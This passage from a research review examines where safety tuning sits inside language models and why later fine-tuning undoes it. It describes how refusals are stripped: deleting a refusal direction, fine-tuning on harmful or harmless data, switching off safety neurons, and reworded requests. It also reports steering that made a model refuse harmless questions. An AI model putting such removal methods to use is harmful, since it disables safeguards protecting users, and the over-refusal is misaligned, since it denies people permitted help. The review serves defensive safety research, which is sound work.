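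In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) also placed safety decisions at late positions in the training data, but did so during pretraining. They inserted a verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", about every hundred words, and ended the text after an unsafe verdict. Chat models with 1.7 billion parameters that were pretrained on this text, and whose later tuning kept the verdicts, produced fewer harmful responses than models with standard training under every kind of pressure tested.

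A staged curriculum leaves both the data and the DPO loss as they are. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted preference pairs by how closely the untuned model's own answer resembled the safe response rather than the unsafe one. They trained on the easiest third first, then the middle third, then the hardest, and after each stage the current model became the new reference copy. They measured how far training had suppressed each token of an unsafe response,

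$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{untuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

At positions 20 to 100, the mean rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the curriculum, averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. When a response had already begun harmfully, the share of harmful continuations fell from about 45% to 23%.

The curriculum strengthened suppression throughout the response and did not shift it towards later tokens. Total suppression roughly tripled, while suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose 2.7 times. Kumar and colleagues call this deeper alignment, but it is better described as stronger suppression overall. Replacing the reference copy may have contributed to the increase, because each stage then starts with a loss of $\log 2$ again and can push the model further from where it began.

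The figure for standard DPO is also surprising. If the logarithms are natural, a mean of 3.3 corresponds to making a typical unsafe token well past the opening about 27 times less likely. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the shallow account, in which late probabilities hardly move. The drop may be this large because the gradient pushing down a rejected token grows as the token's probability falls. Yet these models still often gave harmful continuations, so suppressing the exact words of one harmful answer doesn't guarantee a safe alternative.

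Zhang and colleagues extended the effect of safety tuning further into a response without any additional training. Chat models see a fixed marker where the assistant's turn begins. The researchers reinserted this marker at regular intervals during a response, let the model continue briefly each time, and stopped the response if the model refused. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

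They also trained a linear classifier to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones using the model's internal vector at the inserted marker. It was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, while the same kind of classifier did clearly worse at the last ordinary token of the response. Deep into a response, the model still has the information that the text is harmful and the ability to refuse because of it, but it does not use that information to refuse during ordinary generation. The classifier alone would be modest evidence for this, because 500 tokens of harmful text are easy to recognise and the classifier was trained on labelled examples. The renewed refusals are stronger evidence, since they came from unchanged weights.

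### Token depth and layer depth

A preference loss at a middle layer computes probabilities from that layer's readout, but it still sums log-ratios over the same tokens as a loss at the output. A large change at the first token can therefore lower either loss as much as small changes at all the others. Kojima's losses at layers 11 and 22 did not prevent this.

The layer at which a model computes its refusal and how far that refusal reaches into the response can vary separately. One model might compute its refusal by layer 5 but only in the first three positions, and another might compute it at layer 30 in every position. Either model could have a strong refusal direction in its middle layers. Recovery training extends refusal further into the response using only the output loss, and the inserted marker does so without changing any layer.

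Supervising a middle layer might still affect token depth, for two reasons. First, a middle layer's readout usually predicts the next word less confidently than the output does. Late tokens would then have larger gaps and send back more gradient, although much of it might only teach the layer to predict ordinary wording sooner. Second, attention lets later positions read what earlier positions have computed, but only from lower layers. In a 32-layer model, later positions can read a judgement written at layer 6 from any of the 26 layers above, but one written at layer 30 from only two. A judgement written at a lower layer could therefore influence more of the response, provided that training teaches the model to use it at later positions.

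No published experiment has measured token depth in a model trained with intermediate preference losses. The case for independence would be much weaker if such a model, trained on ordinary preference pairs, suppressed harmful text at token positions 20 to 100 more strongly than a plain DPO model that suppressed the opening equally well. It would be weaker still if the model also returned to refusal more often partway through a harmful response, without having seen any examples of recovery.

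## Where in the network safety tuning sits, and why later training undoes it

If the first few words of a model's answer determine whether it refuses, the computation behind refusal may also occupy only a small part of the network. Researchers have looked for this computation in the directions of the residual stream, the layers and the weights, and how small it looks depends on where they searched.

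### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the residual stream on which refusal depends. They gave each chat model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its vectors at the template tokens, the fixed markers that follow the user's request and open the assistant's turn. For every layer $\ell$ and template position $i$, they took the difference between the two averages:

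$$r_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_{i,\ell}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_{i,\ell}(x),$$

where $H$ contains the harmful requests, $B$ the harmless ones, and $h_{i,\ell}(x)$ is the vector for request $x$. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate. They tried the candidates on 32 further requests of each kind and kept the one whose removal best suppressed refusal and whose addition best induced it, with little other change in behaviour.

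The study covered 13 open models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through preference training and others through supervised fine-tuning. Without modification, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Deleting the direction from the residual stream made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

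Refusal depended on this direction more in some models than in others. In the Llama-2 models, deleting the direction reduced refusal much less when the developers' standard instructions came before the request, so something besides this direction probably also supports refusal in those models.

The result concerns directions and doesn't show how many layers take part. Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction at every layer, so any number of layers could have been writing along it. In the two-block model described earlier, a preference could be spread evenly over both blocks and still vanish when one shared direction is deleted. The removal and addition tests also covered only finished chat models, so we need comparisons with base models to find out what safety tuning added.

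### Layers and weights

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer base model, with its instruction-tuned version on 80 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. It measured the margin $\log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Chaudhury ran the same text through both models, replaced the base model's vectors at one layer with the tuned model's, and recorded how much the margin changed. This technique, called activation patching, had its largest effect in the middle layers. Chaudhury then used a sparse regression to relate the gain in margin to the distance between the two models' vectors at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18.

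This is weak evidence for a single critical layer. The coefficient is negative, so a larger change at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. When neighbouring layers change together, as they usually do, this kind of regression tends to keep one and drop the rest. A patched vector also includes everything the lower layers have added, so a peak at layer 8 doesn't mean tuning changed that layer's weights. Chaudhury also found that four components of the patched vectors reproduce nearly the whole effect, but gives their share of the variance as about 15% in the text and 98.6% in a table. If the larger figure is right, the finding is unsurprising, because components that hold nearly all the variance would reproduce nearly any effect.

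In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied some of a safety-tuned model's weights into its untuned counterpart and counted how many refusals came back. Their largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-tuned version of a 28-layer DeepSeek model. They chose only requests that the tuned model refused and the original answered, including harmless ones that the tuned model refused by mistake. Copying every weight would therefore restore 100 refusals in each column.

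| Weights copied from the tuned model | Refusals of 100 harmful requests | Refusals of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward weights | 61 | 33 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Five layers at the start, middle or end | 8 each | 0 each |
| Feed-forward weights of layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

The feed-forward weights clearly mattered more than the attention weights, though models of this kind also have several times as many of them. The evidence for a particular depth is weaker. Zong and colleagues ran a search that added the feed-forward weights of four layers at each step, always choosing the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of requests. In the second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, that block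 restored only two, one and no refusals out of 30, so its lead over the other blocks was very small. The two pairs also differed in which half of the network mattered. In the Llama pair, the first half restored 18 of 30 refusals on one set of requests and the second half restored none.

The blocks also depended on one another. In the DeepSeek pair, layers 8 to 11 alone restored 13 refusals and layers 16 to 19 alone restored at most 7, but together they restored 29. Adding the last of the seven blocks lowered the total from 64 to 61. Refusal therefore seems to involve a narrow set of directions across a fairly wide range of layers, and no four-layer block could produce much of it alone.

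### What base models already recognise

A model may not need safety tuning to tell harmful requests from normal ones. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers to make this distinction using a model's vector at the last position of the input. They tested every layer in base and chat versions of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than guessing. After it, their accuracy approached 80%, and within a few more layers it passed 95%. Classifiers trained on vectors from the base models did about as well as those trained on vectors from the chat models.

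The base and chat models differed in higher layers. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-chat and found that layers 16 to 24 favoured positive words after normal requests and negative words after harmful ones. Later layers turned these into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. In the base model, the middle layers produced much the same formatting words for both kinds of request. Zhou and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches the model to recognise harmful requests and that safety tuning connects this recognition to a refusal.

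The early layers may be recognising something cruder than harm. The harmful requests came from public safety benchmarks, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a classifier could partly rely on style or alarming vocabulary. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured this problem in their own classifiers for chat models. The classifiers were almost perfect on requests from the sources they were fitted on, but scored 0.83 to 0.96 on requests from other sources, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to look harmful. The recognition is real, but a figure above 95% at layer 4 or 5 overstates how well a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by then.

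### More than one direction

Several researchers dispute that refusal has only one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that it depends on cones, each of which contains every positive mixture of a few basic directions. According to the summary of their work in *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, any of the infinitely many directions in such a cone can control refusal. This doesn't necessarily make refusal harder to remove, because if deleting any one of these directions suppresses it, having more of them means there are more ways to break it.

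*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals for safety reasons resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to lack of ability or an unclear request. But adding any of the directions led to a similar trade-off between correct refusals and unwarranted ones, which suggests that the kinds have a common core.

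Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, identified two directions about 75 degrees apart in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 42-layer chat model. One distinguishes harmful requests from neutral ones, and the other distinguishes questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions, from neutral ones. Removing features aligned with the harm direction at layer 20 cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing features aligned with the other direction cut refusals of questions about the model to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

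The effect of removing each component also varied differently across the layers. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. For the other component, the increases were 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20. With at most 20 test prompts per category, it is reasonably clear that the harm component takes effect only in later layers, but the other component's pattern is uncertain because its confidence interval at layer 20 includes zero. If different kinds of refusal do arise at different depths, supervising any single layer would not suit all of them.

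A more basic objection is that safety may have no separate place in the weights. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) extracted the main directions of the alignment update, the difference between tuned and base weights, in five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. Deleting the main directions from this new update reduced its harmfulness and its benefit to mathematics together, whereas deleting directions specific to safety should have reduced harmfulness more. The update from purely harmful training also overlapped more with the update from purely mathematical training than with the original alignment update. The results were the same for a model safety-tuned only with DPO.

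Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in the models' vectors. Harmful prompts and mathematics prompts used largely the same dimensions, sometimes overlapping more than two sets of harmful prompts did. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable, which seems to contradict both the refusal direction and the simple classifiers, but the measurements differ. They compared the dimensions along which weights or vectors vary most, and two clouds of points can spread along the same dimensions and still have different centres. One direction among thousands could control refusal while accounting for little of the total variation. Their result is more relevant to later training. If learning mathematics and learning to refuse change the same parts of the weights, new training can easily disturb refusal, and protecting a separate region of the weights won't be enough to prevent it.

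### Forgetting harm, or no longer acting on it

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its refusals. They suggested two possible causes, forgetting and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not test whether the models had forgotten anything. A model might stop refusing because it no longer detects that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway.

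A simple equation shows why refusal rates can't settle this. Let $r$ be how strongly the network registers harm, $w$ the strength of the link from that recognition to refusal, and $c$ a general pull towards answering. The margin in favour of refusing is

$$M = w\,r - c ,$$

and the model refuses when $M$ is positive. For a harmless request $r = 0$, so the gap between the margins on harmful and harmless requests is $wr$. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

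| Change | $r$ | $w$ | $c$ | Margin on a harmful request | Gap between harmful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Harm forgotten | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Link weakened | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stronger pull towards answering | 1 | 4 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 4 |

All three changes produce the same margin and so the same behaviour. Researchers have to measure both $r$ and the gap inside the network to tell them apart.

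Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that pretraining gives a model representations of harmful content, safety tuning connects these to refusal, and later training disrupts that connection close to the output. They gave some copies of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training and then fine-tuned each copy on 100 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

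| Llama-3.1-8B version | Before | After training all weights | After training LoRA weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 |

Refusing every unsafe request before the new training gave the models little protection. The Qwen2.5-7B versions failed similarly, giving unsafe answers to 64% to 72% of requests after full fine-tuning. Even when Guo and colleagues chose the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the Llama models gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests.

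The standard Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. They describe this loss of general ability as mild, but guessing would give 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its advantage over chance. Full fine-tuning on so few examples evidently harmed the whole network, although it hurt refusal most.

Their evidence for a break near the output is weaker than their evidence that refusals collapse. Part of it rests on sharpness, a measure of how much small changes to a group of weights affect the probability of refusing. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to request $j$, sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of

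$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j\, g_j^{\top}.$$

After the harmless training, sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward part, compared with 1.2-fold for a science quiz. This rise could be a result of the lost refusals, because unlikely tokens produce larger gradients anyway. That wouldn't explain why the rise appeared only in the last layers, but it makes sharpness a doubtful cause of the lost refusals.

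They also patched vectors from the safe model into the damaged one at the position where the answer begins. The effect grew with depth, and patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. A result close to 100% was almost guaranteed there, because the margin depends only on the final vector, and only a normalisation and the output matrix come after it. Patching at the last layer transfers the combined result of all the earlier layers, so it can't show that the last layer caused the change.

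The recoveries are more informative. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples. A model that had forgotten what harm is would be unlikely to relearn it from ten examples. It could learn to refuse indiscriminately, though, and multiple-choice exams would not reveal that. Starting the model's answer with the opening words of a refusal also reduced unsafe answers, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model. But base models mostly refuse after such an opening too, so this is weak evidence that the damaged model kept its safety training.

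### Reading the same harm signal before and after

Cao and colleagues measured both quantities. They took eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and made 138 fine-tuned versions using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. They fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied the frozen probes to the fine-tuned versions. Freezing the probes let them test whether the original signal was still there, since a newly fitted probe might find harm encoded in some new way.

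They read the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last template token, where the model computes the first word of its answer. The separation between the two kinds of request is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s},$$

where the $\mu$ are the average probe scores and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained after fine-tuning.

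| Probe | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of request (a control) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the harm signal survived in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the signal shrank, and it shrank more in versions where refusal had weakened more (rank correlation −0.87). The control probe, which measured length, shows that fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, but the harm signal followed the loss of refusal much more closely than the length signal did.

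Individual requests fit the same pattern. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful one is 1, the harmful requests that a weakened model complied with were at 0.95 at the end of the request, but at 0.39 just before the answer. Those it still refused were at 0.62 just before the answer.

This is good evidence against forgetting as the main explanation. The model still represents the harm, but less of that signal reaches the point where the answer starts. In the equation, $r$ holds steady and $w$ falls. A stronger pull towards answering would also have changed the scores for harmless requests, which stayed the same. There could still be an extra pull along a direction that the probe doesn't measure. When Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens to a damaged model, the score for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the score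 for compliant words rose earlier and further. The harm signal may weaken and the pull towards answering may strengthen at the same time.

The case against forgetting is less complete for unfamiliar requests, where the signal at the end of the request fell to 0.84 of its original strength in the weakened models. Cao and colleagues also only read the vectors, so they make no causal claim. Arditi and colleagues provide some causal evidence by showing that deleting the refusal direction stops refusals. In the weakened models, a refusal direction computed by their method, the difference of means just before the answer, kept only 0.43 of its separation, which plausibly weakens refusals.

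In the median profiles of each model, the versions that kept refusal and those that lost it began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way up the network, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. This is evidence against the change starting only at the very end of the network.

How much training weakened refusal depended heavily on the kind of harmless data. LoRA training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, weakened refusal in all 21 versions that Cao and colleagues made of the seven main models. Training on school mathematics problems did so in only one of those models. Asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B refused after mathematics training but began to list steps after the same amount of Alpaca training. Cao and colleagues leave the reason open. A plausible one is that many Alpaca prompts are worded like harmful requests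 and every answer starts by complying, so training makes compliant openings more likely after any request worded that way. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related change when the training data included harmful examples, with the model's confidence in words typical of refusals falling along with its safety.

### Building the link a few layers earlier

Pretraining seems to teach the early layers to recognise harm, and safety tuning mainly links that recognition to refusal in the middle and later layers. A preference loss at a middle layer $m$ rewards the readout there for favouring a refusal over a harmful answer. The information needed for that is already available well below $m$, so training can easily lower the loss by forming the same link at an earlier layer. In a model like Llama-2-7B-chat, where the tone of the answer appears between layers 16 and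 24, a loss at layer 16 might move the link down by only a few layers.

Supervising layer 16 would increase layer depth without necessarily increasing persistence. It changes the layer at which the link must be ready, but not the position. The loss uses the stream at the positions that predict the answer's words, starting with the last template token, where Cao and colleagues saw the harm signal shrink. Later fine-tuning sends gradient to the lower layers as well as the upper ones, so it could weaken an early link just as it weakens a late one. The divergence that Cao and colleagues found from 30% of the depth upwards may simply mark where the link is now. If so, moving the link would also move the damage.

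The layers above $m$ are another weakness. Once the auxiliary loss is removed, nothing prevents them from adding a signal for answering that outweighs an intact refusal signal at layer 16. The logit-lens results of Guo and colleagues look much like this.

One argument for the method is that the blocks Zong and colleagues transplanted reinforced one another, so a stronger contribution from the lower layers might also make the upper layers more effective. If later training changed mainly the upper layers, the lower layers' contribution would survive and could preserve some refusals. This would work best in a model whose ordinary safety tuning had left the lower layers contributing little.

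An intermediate preference loss also doesn't specify which internal signal the model should use. Cao and colleagues found that the probe at the last template token flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6%. The second probe flagged fewer requests overall and caught only 27% to 51% of unfamiliar harmful ones, but it appears to follow the content of a request more closely than the inclination to refuse it. A model could satisfy a loss that ranks finished responses by using either signal, even one that responds mainly to alarming words.

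## Training that spreads safety across layers, heads and neurons

Moving a preference to an earlier layer doesn't protect it from later training. Some researchers have tried more direct ways to make safety last. One approach changes how every layer represents harmful text, so that the model has more trouble relearning harmful answers. Another switches off the parts of the network that refusals depend on and trains the rest to refuse without them.

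### Removing harmful information at every layer

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to protect Llama-2-7B-Chat from retraining on harmful answers. They trained it further on 10,000 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a safe one, using a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{safe}} + a\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \text{MMD}(z_\ell, \varepsilon) - b\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} L_{\text{harm},\ell}\Big).$$

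The first term is the ordinary next-token loss on the safe answers. In the second, $z_\ell$ is the feed-forward output of layer $\ell$ while the model processes a harmful answer, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how much two sets of samples differ, so this term makes the vectors for harmful text look like noise. In the third, $L_{\text{harm},\ell}$ is the next-token loss on the harmful answer when the model's output matrix is applied directly to $z_\ell$. The minus sign means that training raises this loss, so the third term is deep supervision in reverse, making the readout at every layer worse at predicting harmful text.

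They tested the method, RepNoise, by retraining the protected model on harmful answers and having a classifier score its replies to new harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). In the table, light and medium retraining used 1,000 examples and heavy retraining used 10,000. Medium and heavy retraining also used larger steps than light retraining.

| Training before the harmful retraining | Light | Medium | Heavy |
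|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety tuning only | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra training on refusals | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Harmful text made less likely at the output | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Harmful text made less likely at every layer | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Noise at every layer | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise (both, at every layer) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Making harmful text less likely at every layer, instead of only at the output, lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.08 after light retraining and from 0.77 to 0.32 after medium retraining. It made little difference after heavy retraining. This comparison may be the closest thing to a test of whether intermediate losses make safety more persistent, and it tentatively suggests that they do. However, the two versions come from separate experiments and may use different coefficients.

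The results also vary widely by chance. With two other random seeds, full RepNoise scored 0.75 and 0.77 after heavy retraining, about the same as no protection. One of those seeds also failed after medium retraining, so even the fall from 0.77 to 0.32 could be luck. Making two passes over the training data instead of one gave 0.78. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and say it is why they didn't average over seeds.

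According to the RepNoise paper, the method resists retraining on harmful answers because of its depth, meaning how far down the network it removes harmful information. The paper tests this by freezing some layers during RepNoise training and then retraining the whole model on harmful answers.

| Layers frozen (numbered 0–31) | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, larger steps |
|---|---|---|---|
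| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No RepNoise training | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Freezing the lowest layers removed all the protection in every test, which is fairly good evidence that the method needs to change those layers. Freezing the last layer alone raised a score to 0.67, yet freezing all twelve layers from 20 to 31, which include the last, did no harm. Variation between runs is the most likely explanation for this inconsistency.

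It is less clear that the lower layers lost information. A linear classifier could still use the layers' vectors to tell harmful question-and-answer pairs from harmless ones, with an average accuracy only 0.003 lower than for the original model. An earlier version with a different coefficient removed significantly more of this information, but a model trained with that coefficient scored 0.65 after heavy retraining. So resistance to retraining didn't follow how much information a linear classifier could read. However, RepNoise mainly targets the ability to write harmful text, which is different from the ability to recognise harm.

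In a further measurement with the logit lens, RepNoise made harmful text less likely fairly evenly across the layers, whereas training at the output alone mainly changed the last layers. But RepNoise had trained the same logit lens readouts used in the measurement, so an even decline was to be expected, much like Kojima's peak at the supervised layer.

The theory behind the method also has a gap. It relies on the rule that processing cannot add information, so no later layer could recover the harmful text if one layer's vector held nothing about it. But the noise term acts on each feed-forward block's output before that output is added to the residual stream, and the stream can still carry the information to later layers.

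### How long the safeguards last

RepNoise protects against a narrow range of retraining data. The protected model scored 0.06 after retraining on 100 examples from the collection used by RepNoise, but 0.74 after retraining on 100 examples from a different collection of harmful questions. When Rosati and colleagues added 230 other examples from the second collection to the protective training, the score fell to 0.01. The protection did extend to unseen categories of harm within the same collection, with no score above 0.14.

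Both models also became more harmful after training on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset that reliably weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' study. The original model's harmfulness score rose from 1.02 to 1.68 on a five-point scale, and the protected model's rose more, from 1.16 to 2.13. Rosati and colleagues still describe this as a successful defence because the protected model's final score is low.

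RepNoise also seems to depend on the model's existing safety tuning, since it was much better at preserving refusals than at creating lasting ones. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08, but retraining on 10,000 examples raised the score to 0.63, even with the smaller steps.

Later evaluations have been harsher. Qi and colleagues argued that the usual tests may overestimate how well such defences work, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. TAR therefore trains directly for safety that persists, without specifying how the network should achieve it. The paper tests TAR against up to 26 kinds of tampering, some of which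 the researchers added after finding that they broke earlier versions of the method.

Rosati, the first author of the RepNoise paper, is now one of the critics. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested RepNoise, TAR and several other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. RepNoise had lowered the model's accuracy to 32.5%. At the four faster retraining speeds, accuracy was back above 60% within about 40 steps. At the slowest, it reached 46.8% after 510 steps. TAR resisted retraining for 66 to 126 steps at the four faster speeds, and at the slowest, accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7%. TAR, which aims at persistence directly, did better than RepNoise, which removes information layer by layer, but neither lasted long at the faster speeds.

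Rosati and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They treat all these safeguards as ways of slowing later training. The number of steps that training needs grows with the distance from the current weights to the wanted ones, and with how sharply the loss curves. A pretrained model's weights are already close to those that most tasks need, so a safeguard can't add much distance. Increasing the curvature works better, and they propose a method that does so. But they also prove that, for a broad class of methods including their own, someone who knows enough about the safeguard can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger. If later training can quickly undo safeguards built to resist it, deep supervision with a preference loss, which wasn't built for this, probably won't hold out longer.

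### Removing information and teaching a preference

RepNoise and an auxiliary preference loss both act on middle layers, but they constrain those layers differently. A low preference loss at layer $m$ means only that the readout used in training ranks the safe answer above the harmful one. RepNoise aims to make the vectors for harmful text look like noise, and if they were indistinguishable from noise, no readout could recover the harmful answer from them.

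In Llama-2-7B, each hidden-state vector has 4,096 dimensions. Training can satisfy a preference loss at a layer by moving this vector along a single direction, and the other 4,095 dimensions can keep everything the model needs to write the harmful answer. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary DPO left the vectors that promote toxic language almost unchanged.

DPO also makes the rejected answer less likely, so at a middle layer it does part of what RepNoise's third term does. The version of RepNoise without noise has some resistance to light retraining and almost none to heavy retraining, and a preference loss at every layer might achieve roughly the same. That is probably optimistic for a set-up like Kojima's, which supervises few layers and gives them little weight. A preference loss can also fall because the safe answer becomes more likely, without the harmful one becoming less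 likely.

After removing information, the protected model answered 71% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests in full, down from 88%, although its scores on general tests hardly changed. A preference loss may avoid this drop.

### Switching off the neurons that refusals depend on

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, approach the problem from the other side. Their concern is that refusals depend on a few thousand neurons in the feed-forward layers, so that anyone who can edit the model can remove them. Their remedy has four steps:

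1. Find the neurons whose activity differs most between harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. These are the candidate safety neurons, and the researchers rank them by the size of the difference.
2. Freeze all of them, and switch off the top fifth.
3. Train the rest of the network with DPO on 1,000 safety preference pairs, together with some harmless requests to preserve general ability. Switch off another fifth of the safety neurons after every 200 training steps, so that all of them are off after step 800.
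4. Switch them all back on when training ends.

The loss is ordinary DPO at the output, but it is computed with the most important neurons switched off. A safety-tuned model already ranks most of the preference pairs correctly, which leaves little gradient to learn from. With those neurons off, the model ranks some pairs wrongly again, so the gradient returns and training has to restore the preference through other neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko start with the most important neurons because switching off minor ones would leave the model almost as safe as before, and so leave little gradient.

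They tested four models. Most of the table uses a score from 0 (refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (a detailed harmful answer), averaged over 313 harmful requests. The last column gives the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled when they were disguised or justified by ten kinds of rewording.

| Model | Neurons removed, first method | Neurons removed, second method | Refusal direction removed | Reworded requests |
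|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

The first removal method is the same one that picked the safety neurons for training, run again on the finished model. Tripling the number of neurons it removed raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The second method picks neurons differently, so the models hadn't just adapted to one way of finding them. For comparison, a defence called Circuit Breaker, which directly alters the internal vectors for harmful text, scored 0.16 against the first method on Llama-3-8B but 0.79 against the second. Changing how a model represents harm evidently doesn't guarantee that its safety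 is well spread.

The most informative experiment varied the training on Gemma-2-2B. All the scores are for the first method of neuron removal.

| Neurons switched off during DPO | Score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.71 |
| None | 0.52 |
| Random neurons, gradually | 0.50 |
| All safety neurons from the start | 0.38 |
| All safety neurons at first, then gradually restored | 0.31 |
| Safety neurons, gradually | 0.23 |

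Plain DPO lowers the score by 0.19. Also removing what the model relied on lowers it by a further 0.14 if done suddenly and 0.29 if done gradually. Plain DPO therefore accounts for about 40% of the total fall of 0.48 seen with gradual removal. Switching off random neurons instead adds almost nothing, so the extra benefit comes from removing what the model relied on.

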